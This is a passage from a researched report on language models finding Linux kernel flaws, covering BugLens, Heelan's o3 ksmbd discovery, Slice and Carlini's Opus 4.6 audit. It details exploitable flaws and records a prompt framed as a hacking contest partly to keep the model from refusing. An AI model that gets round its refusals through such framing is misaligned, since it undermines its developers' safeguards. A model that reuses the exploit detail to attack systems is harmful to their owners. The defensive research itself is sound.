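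The filter reduced Suture's 227 false alarms to nine and kept all 24 real bugs, which raised precision from 10% to about 72%. It cut the 24 CodeQL warnings to three, including the one real bug. Each warning cost about $0.10 to check. Suture's developers had reviewed the warnings by hand and dismissed four of the 24 bugs as false alarms. The BugLens team reported these four bugs, two in the sound drivers and two in the drivers for i2c, a simple connection between chips. The maintainers of the sound drivers had not replied when the paper came out, and the paper lists no fixes or CVEs.

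### The kernel in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

In all four projects, people selected the code and checked the final reports. The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, took people out of the process. At the semifinal in August 2024, nearly 40 automated systems had to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in five programs, one of them the Linux kernel. DARPA (2024) reported that the systems found 22 flaws and patched 15. They found at least one flaw in every program and patched flaws in four. lkmidas (2025), a member of the team 42-b3yond-6ug, wrote in *Two-year Recap* that the organisers had planted 59 flaws, and recalled that the systems had four hours for each program.

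The kernel was probably the program without a patch. Wheeler (2024) wrote on a security mailing list that the tools had "struggled with the Linux kernel", and that this was unsurprising given the kernel's size. According to lkmidas, only the team 42-b3yond-6ug found a flaw in it. Team Atlanta, another finalist, wrote that no system had worked properly on the kernel, but DARPA's statement that flaws were found in every program supports lkmidas's account. 42-b3yond-6ug's system searched for flaws with static analysis and fuzzers, including syzkaller, and used a language model only to write patches, so its success is not evidence that models could find kernel flaws.

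The rules help explain why models played such a small part. Team Atlanta had planned to collect suspicious code with static analysis and filter it with language models, much as LLift does. It then learned that a system had to submit an input that crashed the program. The organisers' practice example was CVE-2021-43267, in the kernel's code for TIPC, a protocol that connects the machines of a cluster. The kernel used one length in a message to reserve memory for an encryption key, but a different length to copy the key. A careful reader can see this in a few lines of code, but triggering it requires bringing TIPC into the right state and building a message that reaches the faulty copy. Fuzzers routinely produce crashing inputs, so the team switched to fuzzing.

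The semifinal therefore tested whether a system could trigger a kernel flaw within a few hours, which is harder than recognising one. The organisers dropped the kernel from the 2025 final. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, later reported that 42-b3yond-6ug had extended its system and found twelve vulnerabilities in the kernel and related components.

### Newer models as judges

The models in these systems are now old. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a newer one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 of April 2026, could be trusted to dismiss warnings. The test used 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, 40 of which pointed to real bugs. In three of the four set-ups, the model made the final decision. Two of these used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which could search the complete kernel source. The fourth was a new system called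 Evident, in which a conventional analyser made the final decision.

| Set-up, all with GPT-5.5 | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs removed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid discarding real bugs | 123 | 11 |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| Evident | 102 | 0 |

BugLens did not keep its perfect record from 2025. This is partly because the new labels count any error that can occur, whether or not it matters for security, so the team switched off the part of BugLens that judges harm. The labels also include a vulnerability that both the earlier filtering by a model and a manual review had missed.

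That vulnerability was in a sound driver, which reads a number from the user, rejects it if it is above 16, and then uses it as the limit of a loop that fills a 16-element array. The number is 64 bits long, but the driver stores it in a 32-bit variable after the check. The value −(2³² − 17) passes the check because it is negative, but its lowest 32 bits are 17, so the loop writes one element past the end of the array. GPT-5.5 can follow this arithmetic when someone points it out, but a model that sees a check directly before the write could easily assume the code is safe and stop looking.

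In Evident, the model writes a harness, a small C program that sets up the driver's data and calls the suspicious code. Frama-C, an established analyser, then tries to prove that no input can cause the error. Evident removes the warning only if the proof succeeds. The model could build the same mistake into the harness, for example by letting the number range only from 0 to 16. Evident therefore makes every numeric input cover the full range of its type and checks that the harness doesn't narrow that range afterwards. It also checks that the analysis reaches the code named in the warning. These checks catch common mistakes but don't prove that the harness covers everything the real driver can do. An average case took about ten minutes and cost $0.50, against $1.20 for Codex.

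Forty bugs are also a small sample. Although none were missed, the true miss rate could still be about 7%, and 39 of the 40 came from one tool's warnings about two groups of drivers. Even so, the results suggest that dismissing warnings still required a conventional tool with newer models, at least up to GPT-5.5, though stronger models have come out since. KNighter's approach has a successor, *TyPatch* (2026), which turns patches into rules about the order in which code may use an object.

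Models did come to depend less on other tools to supply candidates when looking for bugs. From May 2025 on, they found kernel flaws by reading the code themselves, and OpenAI's multi-agent run of November 2026 produced working exploits for 948 kernel flaws. Li and colleagues point out that one execution that triggers the error is enough to confirm a bug, while dismissing a warning means ruling out every execution. A model that finds bugs can be wrong often, as long as something else tests its claims, but when a model wrongly dismisses a warning, nobody looks at that code again.

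### How much of the result belongs to the model

Two of the teams ran the same model on the same warnings twice, first with a plain question and then with the full system. A good filter keeps every real bug and removes every false alarm.

| System and warnings | Model | Plain question: real bugs kept | Plain question: false alarms kept | Full system: real bugs kept | Full system: false alarms kept |
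|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLift, 13 real and 27 false | GPT-4 | 2 | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| BugLens, 22 real and 98 false | o3-mini | 4 | 7 | 22 | 3 |
| BugLens, same warnings | GPT-4.1 | 19 | 23 | 21 | 9 |
| BugLens, same warnings | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 24 | 10 | 3 |
| BugLens, same warnings | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 | 51 | 9 | 2 |

With GPT-4 and o3-mini, most of the result came from the steps and rules around the model. LLift's score of 13 out of 13 overstates its performance, because the real bugs in this test were the ones LLift had already found. Even the plain question relied on a static analyser, which had reduced millions of lines of code to a short list of suspicious places.

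The other rows show that the same steps can also do harm. With the full BugLens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised far fewer false alarms but dismissed 13 of the 22 real bugs, whereas with the plain question it dismissed only one. The BugLens prompts were developed mainly with o3-mini and may suit that model better. A result from such a system therefore can't be credited to the model or the prompts alone.

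KNighter's results depended about as much on the model as on the procedure. On 20 of the patches, o3-mini produced 12 valid checkers with the full procedure and 8 when it had to write the checker in one step. With the full procedure, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 produced 11 each, but Gemini 2 Flash produced only 4, largely because it called functions that the analyser doesn't have. People spent about 40 hours preparing the three worked examples in KNighter's prompts.

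KernelGPT comes closest to isolating what a model adds, because the fuzzer stayed the same and only the descriptions changed. Adding SyzDescribe's descriptions reduced the average number of distinct crashes per run from 16.0 to 13.7, while adding GPT-4's increased it to 17.7. The fuzzer found none of the 24 new bugs without GPT-4's descriptions. But syzkaller found the inputs, and the kernel's own checks detected the errors. GPT-4 wrote descriptions at a few cents per call, a job that experts had already done by hand for thousands of system calls.

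Evident shows most clearly what the model and the analyser each contributed. The model determined how much work the system saved, and the analyser and its checks kept the system from discarding real bugs. With weaker models it removed fewer false alarms, 78 with GPT-5.4 mini compared with 102 with GPT-5.5, but it discarded no real bugs with any of the four models that Li and colleagues tried. When they let GPT-5.5 choose the range of the inputs and switched off the checks on the harness, the system discarded nine real bugs. When they undid both changes but let GPT-5.5 overrule the analyser, it discarded four, three of them because the model made mistakes about how C handles integers.

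## May 2025: OpenAI's o3 finds an unknown flaw in the kernel's file-sharing server

LLift, KNighter and similar systems relied heavily on conventional tools. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (2025), by the security researcher Sean Heelan, describes a test without them. Heelan sent kernel source code to OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and read the replies. o3 could not search the rest of the kernel, run anything or use other tools. In eight of 100 attempts, it found a flaw that Heelan had already found by hand. When Heelan gave it more code, it also reported a flaw he had not known about, now CVE-2025-37899. This flaw depends on several connections sharing one object, and as far as Heelan knew, nobody had publicly described a language model finding a flaw of this kind.

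### The file server and the known flaw

Both flaws are in ksmbd, a part of the kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol. Doyensec, a security firm that also searched ksmbd for flaws, explains in *ksmbd vulnerability research* (2025) that ksmbd handles file operations inside the kernel for speed and leaves jobs such as managing accounts to an ordinary program. Developers marked ksmbd experimental until kernel version 6.6, and it is still off by default. A flaw in it therefore matters only on machines whose administrators have turned it on, but an attacker can reach those machines over the network.

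Heelan had been auditing ksmbd by hand, as a break from building tools with language models. When o3 came out, the flaws from that audit made a convenient test. Heelan chose CVE-2025-37778, a use-after-free in the code that logs users in through Kerberos, a widely used network login system. ksmbd keeps a record of each client's session, and this record holds the address of another one that describes the user. The flaw arises as follows:

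1. A client that already has a valid session logs in again.
2. ksmbd releases the session's user record, on the assumption that the Kerberos routine will supply a new one.
3. The routine can fail before it does so. ksmbd then returns an error, but the session still holds the old address.
4. Other code follows that address into memory that ksmbd has released.

Finding the flaw requires working out how a session becomes valid, noticing that the Kerberos routine can finish without supplying a new record, and recognising that other code may still use the old one. Heelan considered the flaw "not trivial" but thought he could explain it to a colleague in only ten minutes. He counted about 3,300 lines in the ksmbd functions on the path from a packet's arrival to the faulty access.

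### Choosing the code and writing the prompt

Heelan wanted to select the code by a rule that an automatic tool could follow. In ksmbd, each SMB command has its own handler. Heelan took the handler for setting up a session and every function it reaches within three levels of calls, then added the code that reads a request from the network, chooses the handler and closes the connection afterwards. This added code shows how ksmbd prepares the data, and Heelan expected o3 to produce more false reports without it. The selection came to about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens. A tool could apply the same rule to any handler, but Heelan had picked three levels because that was just enough to include all the code behind this flaw.

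In *system_prompt_uafs.prompt*, Heelan told o3 to look for use-after-frees. He asked it to write down the path from the entry point to the flaw and work out how an attacker could satisfy each condition on that path. It was to ask for any important definition that was missing, and to report nothing rather than something false or hypothetical. In a second file, *ksmbd_explainer.prompt*, he described the two parts of the server and told o3 to trust the part outside the kernel. Heelan had not tested whether any of these instructions helped, and compared the whole prompt to "saying a prayer".

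### Eight runs in a hundred

Heelan ran the same prompt 100 times on each of three models. o3 found the Kerberos flaw in eight runs, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 in three and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. Heelan also reported that o3 found no bug in 66 runs and that "the remaining 28 reports" were false. With the eight successful runs, o3's figures add up to 102, perhaps because a few runs contained two reports or Heelan miscounted, but the difference is too small to matter.

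In the 2024 tests, GPT-4 called most repaired functions vulnerable, while o3 most often missed a flaw that was there. Of the 36 times o3 did report something, it was right 8 times, or about 22%. The two results are not directly comparable, because Heelan discouraged doubtful reports in the prompt and did not publish a run on the repaired code. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often o3 would raise a false alarm about code without this flaw.

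Heelan concluded that o3 was two to three times as good as Sonnet 3.7 on this benchmark, but this is uncertain because there were so few successes. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in five. If o3 and Sonnet 3.5 were equally good, a gap as large as the one between them would appear less than one time in a hundred.

Sonnet 3.7 may also have been at a disadvantage. Heelan noticed that o3's answers read like finished bug reports, while Sonnet's read like a work log. KTibow, a commenter in the discussion *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday* (2025), suspected that Heelan had not turned on Sonnet's thinking mode, so it had to reason in the report itself. If so, only o3 reasoned at length before answering.

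### A second flaw, in the logoff code

Heelan wanted to know whether a simpler tool could give o3 whole files instead of choosing one handler at a time, so the second test included all the command handlers, which take up about 9,000 lines of a single file. With the code for setting up, dispatching and closing connections, the input came to about 12,000 lines, or 100,000 tokens. o3 found the Kerberos flaw in one of 100 runs.

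While reading the output of the other runs, Heelan came across a report about the handler for logging off. It described a flaw that involves the same user record but a different mistake. SMB lets a client use two network connections for one session, for example to transfer data faster. ksmbd may process requests from the two connections at the same time, on different processors. Suppose that a client has connections A and B, both attached to the same session:

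1. A request to write a file arrives on B. ksmbd marks the session as in use, so that nothing will release the session's record. It does not do the same for the user record that the session refers to.
2. Before the write has finished, a logoff request arrives on A.
3. The logoff handler waits for the other requests on A to finish. It does not wait for those on B.
4. The handler releases the user record and then clears the address in the session.
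5. The write on B is still running and looks up the user. If it does so between the release and the clearing, it reads memory that may already hold something else. If it does so after the clearing, it finds no address and can crash the kernel.

Each handler looks reasonable when read alone. The logoff handler even waits for running requests to finish and clears the address as precautions. Only a reader who knows that a session can have a second connection can see the mistake. Fuzzers are poorly suited to finding such a flaw. Syzkaller makes little progress in SMB code after the handshake, and to trigger this flaw it would also have to attach a second connection and then hit a short interval.

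Kernel developers accepted the report and fixed the flaw. The official record, published on 20 May 2025 and available in OSV's *ksmbd* (2025), confirms the cause, though its example is a second connection joining the session rather than one writing a file. On the five-level scale, o3 had located and explained a flaw. Heelan's post includes no program that triggers it, so o3's statement that the flaw would let an attacker run code in the kernel was a prediction, and a fairly confident one for a flaw that depends on such exact timing.

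### What the report revealed about Heelan's own fix

For the Kerberos flaw, Heelan had proposed clearing the user record's address immediately after releasing the record, so that later code would find no address instead of the address of released memory. The logoff handler already did this, but o3's report explained that it was not enough, because another connection can use the record in the short time between the release and the clearing. The Kerberos code didn't prevent this either, so Heelan's fix had left part of the problem in place.

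Heelan knew that two connections could share a session, and had used this to reach an earlier flaw in ksmbd, but had not thought of it when writing the fix. Heelan then reread o3's reports on the Kerberos flaw. Some contained the same incomplete fix, but others included a warning that clearing the address would not be enough, because of shared sessions. Heelan wrote that, in theory, using o3 from the start would have led to a better fix. But there were so many false reports that Heelan might not have read the correct ones closely enough to notice the warning.

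### How many runs are enough

A model that succeeds in 8% of runs can still be useful, because running it again is easy. If one run finds a given flaw with probability *p*, it misses with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* independent runs all miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one of them finds the flaw is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

To reach 95%, *N* has to be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). For the success rates that Heelan measured, this gives:

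| Test | Success per run | Runs for a 50% chance | Runs for a 95% chance | Input for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 3,300 lines | 8% | 9 | 36 | about 1 million tokens |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, 3,300 lines | 3% | 23 | 99 | about 2.7 million tokens |
| o3, 12,000 lines | 1% | 69 | 299 | about 30 million tokens |

Showing o3 all the handlers at once thus required about 30 times as much input for the same chance of finding the Kerberos flaw. Going through the handlers one by one would take less input unless there were more than about 30 of them. But it could miss flaws like the second one, because the logoff handler and the functions it calls would probably not have included the code that attaches a second connection to a session.

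These estimates are rough because each is based on only 100 runs. Eight successes in 100 runs are consistent with a true success rate of about 3.5% to 15%, so a 95% chance of at least one success could take between 20 and 85 runs. One success in 100 is consistent with a rate of 0.03% to 5.4%, so the estimate of 299 runs could be as low as 55 or higher than 10,000.

The new flaw has no measured rate. Simon Willison's blog post of the same title says that o3 found it in one of the 100 runs, but Heelan gives that figure only for the Kerberos flaw and mentions just "a report" of the new one. If the new flaw's rate was 1%, 100 runs had a 63% chance of finding it, so Heelan was somewhat lucky. Someone looking for unknown flaws cannot calculate *N* in advance, because *p* differs from flaw to flaw and may be zero for some. A hundred runs without a report would not rule out a flaw with a rate of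 1%, because that many runs would miss it 37% of the time.

More runs also produce more false reports, in the same proportion as before. In the smaller test there were 3.5 false reports for each true one. Heelan put the ratio at about 50 to one after the larger test, without publishing the counts. (Two correct reports in 100 runs would also give one in 50, so Heelan may have been counting runs rather than false reports.) Suppose that dismissing a false report takes ten minutes, as long as Heelan would need to explain the real flaw. The false reports for each true one would then take about 35 minutes to dismiss in the smaller test and more than eight hours in the larger one. The 299 runs would produce about three true reports of the Kerberos flaw and 150 false ones, which would take 25 hours to dismiss.

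Taking a vote among the runs, as LLift did, would not have helped here. A majority vote improves accuracy when a model is right more often than wrong, but o3 reported no bug in two thirds of its runs, so the vote would have missed the flaw. Something other than the model had to pick out the correct answer, and in this experiment Heelan, who already knew ksmbd well, did so.

### The objections

Some readers thought Heelan's post claimed too much. A commenter on the forum Lobsters complained that Heelan was using "find" very loosely for a success rate of 8%, let alone 1%. Another noted that the correct reports were mixed in with wrong ones, and that only a skilled person could tell which deserved a closer look. Retr0id made the same point in *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday* and expected the largest gains to come from automating that judgment.

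In reply to a critical reader of the post, Heelan wrote that it would not matter if 99% of a model's output were nonsense, as long as something reliable checked it. The post describes language models as much closer to a human auditor than to a fuzzer, but in the reply Heelan found it more useful to treat them like fuzzing, "where you are sampling from a distribution".

The comparison with fuzzing is incomplete, though, because a fuzzer's crashes and KASAN reports are evidence of an error, while o3's reports were only arguments that one existed. The commenter moyix proposed getting such evidence by having an agent send inputs to an unmodified ksmbd until KASAN reported an error. This should work for the Kerberos flaw, which can occur within a single request, but it would be less reliable for the logoff flaw, which is a race condition.

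Heelan's help with the input is a more serious limitation. He used his expertise to choose a part of the kernel that was known to contain flaws and was small enough to fit in a prompt. He also told the model to look for use-after-frees, much as the prompts of Ullah and colleagues had named the kind of flaw in 2023. Heelan disclosed all of this, and the larger test didn't depend on his choice of handler. But every published run named the kind of flaw. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for would have to repeat the search for each kind, at several times the cost, or use a broader prompt with an unknown success rate.

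The same critical reader also found it unsurprising that the new flaw was "semantically related" to the one Heelan was using as a test. Heelan did not respond to that point, but did respond to the reader's larger argument that models predict text and do not reason about code. Heelan had no interest in what counts as reasoning, and suggested replacing "o3 was able to comprehend this" with "o3 was able to solve this", a claim one could make just as well about a fuzzer.

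The two flaws in ksmbd's code are similar, since both release the same user record too early, but Heelan's prompt, as he describes it, did not mention the Kerberos flaw. The logoff flaw also depended on shared sessions, which Heelan had overlooked when fixing the Kerberos flaw, so o3 could not have found it by looking for an exact copy. o3 is also unlikely to have relied on memory of published reports. As a commenter on Lobsters pointed out, the CVE for the Kerberos flaw dated from about 1 May 2025, probably too late for o3's training data, and the logoff flaw had no public record. Because the flaws are similar, the result shows only that o3 could find a second flaw in code that an expert had already identified as weak, which is easier than finding one anywhere in the kernel.

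### A rerun with GPT-5

Heelan planned to repeat the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and newer Claude models. In the meantime the developer noperator reran the Kerberos benchmark with OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. *slice*, noperator's account of the rerun, describes a tool of that name that starts from all of ksmbd, 58 files with 26,400 lines, and finds the suspicious places with the static analyser CodeQL. CodeQL's standard rules for use-after-frees found nothing, probably because they are designed to avoid false alarms. noperator wrote a much looser rule, which reported almost every place where code might use something that other code had released. The models then narrowed down the list:

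| Step | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Loose CodeQL rule | 1,722 |
| Release and use at most three calls apart | 217 |
| GPT-5 mini: is the later use reachable, and is it the same object? | 9 |
| GPT-5: can it really happen, and under what conditions? | 1 |

The remaining candidate was the Kerberos flaw. noperator ran the two model steps ten times, and they found it every time, at an average cost of $3.35. One of the ten runs also reported a second flaw, in code for a fast type of network connection, but noperator had not yet checked that report. The runs therefore produced at most one false report for ten true ones, compared with 28 false reports for eight true ones in Heelan's smaller test.

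Ten successes in ten runs put GPT-5's true success rate very probably above 70%, compared with 8% for o3. But more than the model had changed. o3 had to find the release and the later use among 3,300 lines, whereas GPT-5 received both places for each candidate and had to decide whether the danger was real. Narrow questions of this kind had already worked well in LLift and BugLens. noperator had also adjusted the CodeQL rule until it caught this particular flaw. Separating the model's effect from the tool's would require giving GPT-5 Heelan's original prompt or using o3 inside Slice.

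None of Slice's ten runs reported the logoff flaw that o3 had found, although that version of the kernel presumably still contained it. Slice keeps a candidate only if a chain of function calls connects the release of memory to its later use. In the logoff flaw, the two happen in separate requests on separate connections, so there may be no such chain. This filter made Slice reliable for the known flaw, but it probably also excluded the logoff flaw.

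Heelan's next published experiment was on QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) reports that an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 found a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, and that agents using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 then wrote more than 40 working exploits for it. This time a program checked the results, so nobody had to read through false claims. If an exploit was supposed to open a connection that QuickJS cannot normally open, the program waited for that connection.

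Heelan argued that with a fast and accurate check of this kind, the main limit on what an organisation finds is the number of tokens it can afford. Heelan also warned that QuickJS is far smaller and simpler than the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox, and that the result did not prove agents could manage harder targets. Heelan therefore asked AI companies to test their next models against the Linux kernel and Firefox, and to publish the number of tokens spent and exploits obtained, even if there were no exploits.

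## Late 2025 to March 2026: reports to the kernel's security team turn from wrong to right

Anyone who thinks they have found a kernel vulnerability can report it privately to the kernel's security team, a small group of developers who forward it to the people in charge of the affected code. During 2025, language models led to many more reports but few real flaws. In early 2026 the number of reports grew severalfold, and most of them were correct. In the same months Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, audited the kernel with a short script and the company's newest model, Claude Opus 4.6.

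### The poor reports of 2025

In June 2025 the kernel maintainer Christian Brauner, posting as brauner, complained that the security team was getting "really strange" reports that described the system's normal behaviour as a vulnerability. Others, which he thought a bot had almost certainly written, concerned modified kernels that the kernel project does not publish. Someone from systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux systems, replied that their project had received at least four such reports in two weeks. Some included instructions to run commands that do not exist.

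By July, Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior kernel maintainers, was seeing several false reports a week. Posting as gregkh, he blamed one on "the inability of the tool to actually parse C code". He also asked why people expected a language model to do better than a compiler, and why they did not test their proposed changes.

Heelan's test of o3 in May 2025 suggests why there were so many false reports. If Heelan had not checked o3's findings, the kernel's developers would have received mostly false reports, even though o3 was one of the best models of the time.

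A false report takes more time than it deserves. Willy Tarreau, who also works on the security team, wrote in a comment on the news site LWN that maintainers respond quickly and "with topmost priority" to every report the team forwards to them, even when the issue turns out to be minor (wtarreau, 2026, *Nice post!*).

Still, the kernel's developers could cope. In a November 2025 post, Kroah-Hartman put the number of hallucinated reports at about one a week, "not bad overall" compared with other projects. He also mentioned a real security bug recently found with an AI tool. The people who found it had confirmed it before reporting it and had included a patch. Smaller projects had a harder time. According to *AI bug reports went from junk to legit overnight* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), an interview with Kroah-Hartman for The Register, false reports led the developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer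 program, to stop paying rewards for bugs.

### A script that goes through the kernel file by file

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The company said the model had already found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting (Axios, *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, 2026). Carlini said on a podcast that most of that code came from OSS-Fuzz, a service that runs fuzzers on open-source software, and that he had picked it so that nobody could say the code was untested (Security Cryptography Whatever, *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini*, 2026). Work on the kernel followed, and Carlini presented the results in March at Unprompted, a security conference.

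In *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, Lynch (2026) reconstructs the script from the talk. The script goes through the kernel's source files one at a time and, for each, starts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can search the source and run programs. The prompt presents the task as a hacking contest, with instructions to find a vulnerability and the file's name as a hint. The agent then saves a description of the most serious flaw it has found to a folder.

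Carlini used the contest story partly to keep the model from refusing. He added the hint because the model tends to do much the same thing each time it gets the same prompt. Naming a different file gives the model a different place to start, though it sometimes finds a flaw elsewhere.

In Lynch's version, the script covers every file. On the podcast, Carlini said he chose files that seemed interesting and that an ordinary program could reach, and went over them perhaps five or ten times. Some of the work was wasted on drivers that were not loaded, which did not bother him. Carlini thought he would still beat the model on 300 self-contained lines, given equal time, but he could not read every file in the kernel.

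People did far less of the work than in Heelan's test of o3. Carlini's prompt did not specify a type of flaw, and the agent could look up whatever else it needed, unlike the models tested on single functions in 2023 and 2024.

One pass over the files is not enough, however. In the OSS-Fuzz project, Carlini's team ran the model about 20 times from each starting point, and some starting points yielded a bug in only two runs. If a flaw turns up in 10% of runs, five passes have a 41% chance of finding it and ten passes have a 65% chance. The kernel audit must therefore have missed many flaws that Opus 4.6 could find. Carlini stopped because there was so much other software to examine. He did not say what the audit cost or how often a run succeeded, except that the rate was "definitely not 1 in 1,000".

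### Five fixes

Lynch searched the kernel's history and found five fixes for flaws that Carlini had reported or repaired himself:

| Part of the kernel | What it does | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| NFS server | shares files over a network | write past the end of a buffer |
| io_uring | lets programs queue many reads and writes at once | read past the end of an array |
| futex | lets threads wait for one another | use-after-free |
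| ksmbd | shares files using SMB | use-after-free when a client disconnects from a shared folder |
| ksmbd, connection set-up | agrees on the terms of a direct connection | mistake in handling a number's sign |

The io_uring flaw is a counting mistake. A program's queued requests sit in an array, and some take up two places. The code that lists the queue for debugging must check whether the second half of a double request would lie beyond the end of the array. Carlini explains in *io_uring/fdinfo* that the code tested a counter that went up only at double requests, instead of the position it was about to read. When a double request began at the last place in the array, the test could pass and the kernel would read past the end. Carlini's fix makes the code test the position.

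A newer system call in the futex code, which moves waiting threads from one queue to another, used to let the caller give different settings for the two queues. Its developers had allowed this for a feature that the kernel did not have yet. Zijlstra (2026) writes in *futex* that Carlini's "LLM found" that different settings could lead to a use-after-free. The kernel now requires the settings to match, as an older version of the call already did.

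At least one of these flaws, the io_uring mistake, was recent. It arrived with Linux 6.19, the version before the one then in preparation, according to a summary by the io_uring maintainer Jens Axboe in *Merge tag 'io_uring-7.0-20260327'* (Torvalds, 2026). At the conference Carlini said that he had "a number of remotely exploitable heap buffer overflows" in the kernel. (The heap is memory that the kernel allocates in pieces as it runs.) Only the NFS fix is described that way, so he was probably including flaws that were not yet public.

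### The overflow in the NFS server

Carlini chose to explain the NFS flaw in his talk. NFS lets one machine use files stored on another. A client that needs part of a file to itself asks the server for a lock and gives the name of the lock's owner. The name can be up to 1,024 bytes long. If another client already holds the lock, the server refuses the request and reports who the holder is.

Networks lose messages, and a client that gets no answer sends its request again. To avoid carrying out the same request twice, the server keeps a copy of its last reply and sends that instead. The buffer for this copy holds 112 bytes. Layton (2026), in *nfsd*, the patch that repaired the flaw, explains that the size came from replies to requests to open a file. A refused lock can need much more. The fixed parts of that reply take 32 bytes, so with the longest allowed name it comes to

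32 + 1,024 = 1,056 bytes.

The server copied the reply into the buffer without checking its length, so up to 944 bytes (1,056 − 112) went past the end of the buffer, into memory that belonged to something else. These bytes are all part of the name, which comes last in the reply, so an attacker can choose them.

Both clients send legal requests. The first client's name is unusually long, but the server handles it correctly when granting the lock, because that reply does not repeat the name. The overflow happens when the server replies to the second client, whose request can be ordinary. Someone reading the line that copies the reply will see the danger only if they realise that the reply may contain text a different client sent earlier. A test with one client would never trigger the overflow. The logoff flaw that o3 found in ksmbd also needed a second connection, in that case to the same session.

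Carlini thought so many people had overlooked the flaw because it required several clients to send messages in the right order. But he found it easy to follow once he had read the model's report. He said he had so far understood every flaw the models reported, and none had been like the moves by the Go program AlphaGo that no human player would have thought of.

The developer who added the buffer made it big enough for the largest reply it then had to hold. Lynch reprints the description of that change, dated 22 September 2003, which says that support for locks would follow "soon". Layton suspected that the overflow appeared when that support was added, but had not looked into it. Whoever added the lock support apparently did not revisit the buffer's size. The flaw was therefore at most about 22 and a half years old when Layton posted the fix on 24 February 2026, slightly less than the 23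 years in the headlines.

The fix adds seven lines and removes two. The server now checks the reply's length and does not keep a copy if the reply is too long. Layton decided against a bigger buffer because it would have enlarged the record of every lock owner, and few owners have long names.

OSV's *CVE-2026-31402* (2026) lists the flaw's severity as 9.8 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31402* rates it "Important" and warns that an attacker might crash the server or run code on it without logging in. Both ratings are based on what the flaw could allow, and they apply only to machines that run the kernel's NFS server. Lynch wrote that an attacker could use the flaw to read kernel memory, but Layton and Red Hat describe only a write.

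### Several hundred crashes that nobody had checked

The five fixes were a small part of what the model had produced. Carlini said at the conference that he had several hundred more kernel crashes but no time to check them, and that he would not send the maintainers "potential slop".

Lynch, commenting as mtlynch, explained that the five reports were the confirmed ones and that Carlini had not reviewed most of the rest. He was answering readers who thought all the others were false. Carlini had presumably looked at more than five and rejected some, but he has not published how many, so the share of correct reports in the audit is unknown. In similar work of his own with Opus 4.6, Lynch put the share of false reports below 20%, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026).

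Anthropic's work on the Firefox browser gives a better idea of how often a crash reveals a security flaw. Opus 4.6 produced 122 inputs that made Firefox crash with a memory error. Carlini said that Mozilla, which develops Firefox, confirmed all of them as bugs, but he recalled that only about 22, or 18%, received CVEs. Kernel crashes may well reveal security flaws less often, because several passes over the same files can produce the same crash more than once, and some crashes may require administrator rights.

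When there is no crash to confirm a flaw, Carlini has a second copy of the model check the first one's work. He described this method for web software, not for the kernel. The second copy receives the report as if a stranger had sent it and tries to reproduce the flaw on a clean installation. The most common false finding comes from code that the model itself adds early in a long session to skip the login while testing. Hours later, after replacing its earlier notes with summaries several times, the model comes across this code and reports it as a vulnerability. The second copy can't reproduce the flaw because the clean installation doesn't contain that code.

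Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the database Redis, made a similar point in the discussion that InfoQ quotes, saying that a report often disappears before a person sees it if a second set of models can't reproduce the flaw. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher and one of the podcast's hosts, went further and called such agents "a superset of both fuzzing and static analysis". Ptacek argued that static analysers produce long lists of possible bugs that people must sort through, and fuzzers produce crashes that stay unexplained for months, whereas an agent finds a possible bug, tests whether it is real and explains how an attacker could reach the code. That description fits the NFS report, which came with diagrams of the messages between the server and its two clients. It fits the backlog of several hundred crashes less well, because fuzzers have also left crashes waiting for a person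 to look at them for years.

Models were also still much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini recalled that in the Firefox project, Opus 4.6 had turned a flaw into a working exploit in one or two of about 500 attempts. He thought a person could do this much better and faster, but no earlier model had shown any sign of being able to do it.

### What the maintainers counted

At the end of March 2026, Tarreau wrote in another comment on LWN, which Willison (2026) reprinted, that the security team had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. Over the past year the number had reached about ten a week, and the whole increase was "AI slop". Since the beginning of 2026 the team had received five to ten a day, most of them correct, and had brought in more maintainers to help.

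These numbers imply that the number of correct reports rose greatly, as well as their proportion. The estimates below assume that all the early reports were correct, that the extra ones in 2025 were all wrong, and that "most" means more than half.

| Period | Reports a week | Correct reports a week |
|---|---|---|
| About early 2024 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| 2025 | about 10 | 2 to 3 |
| January to March 2026 | 35 to 70 | more than 18 to 35 |

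Correct reports thus became at least six times as common within a few months. The figures are rough, since Tarreau gave them from memory and the daily rate may not hold at weekends. They are also hard to reconcile with Kroah-Hartman's estimate of one hallucinated report a week in November 2025, when there were seven or eight bad reports a week by Tarreau's figures. The two may have counted different things, since a report can be worthless without inventing anything, for example if it describes a real behaviour that is not a fault.

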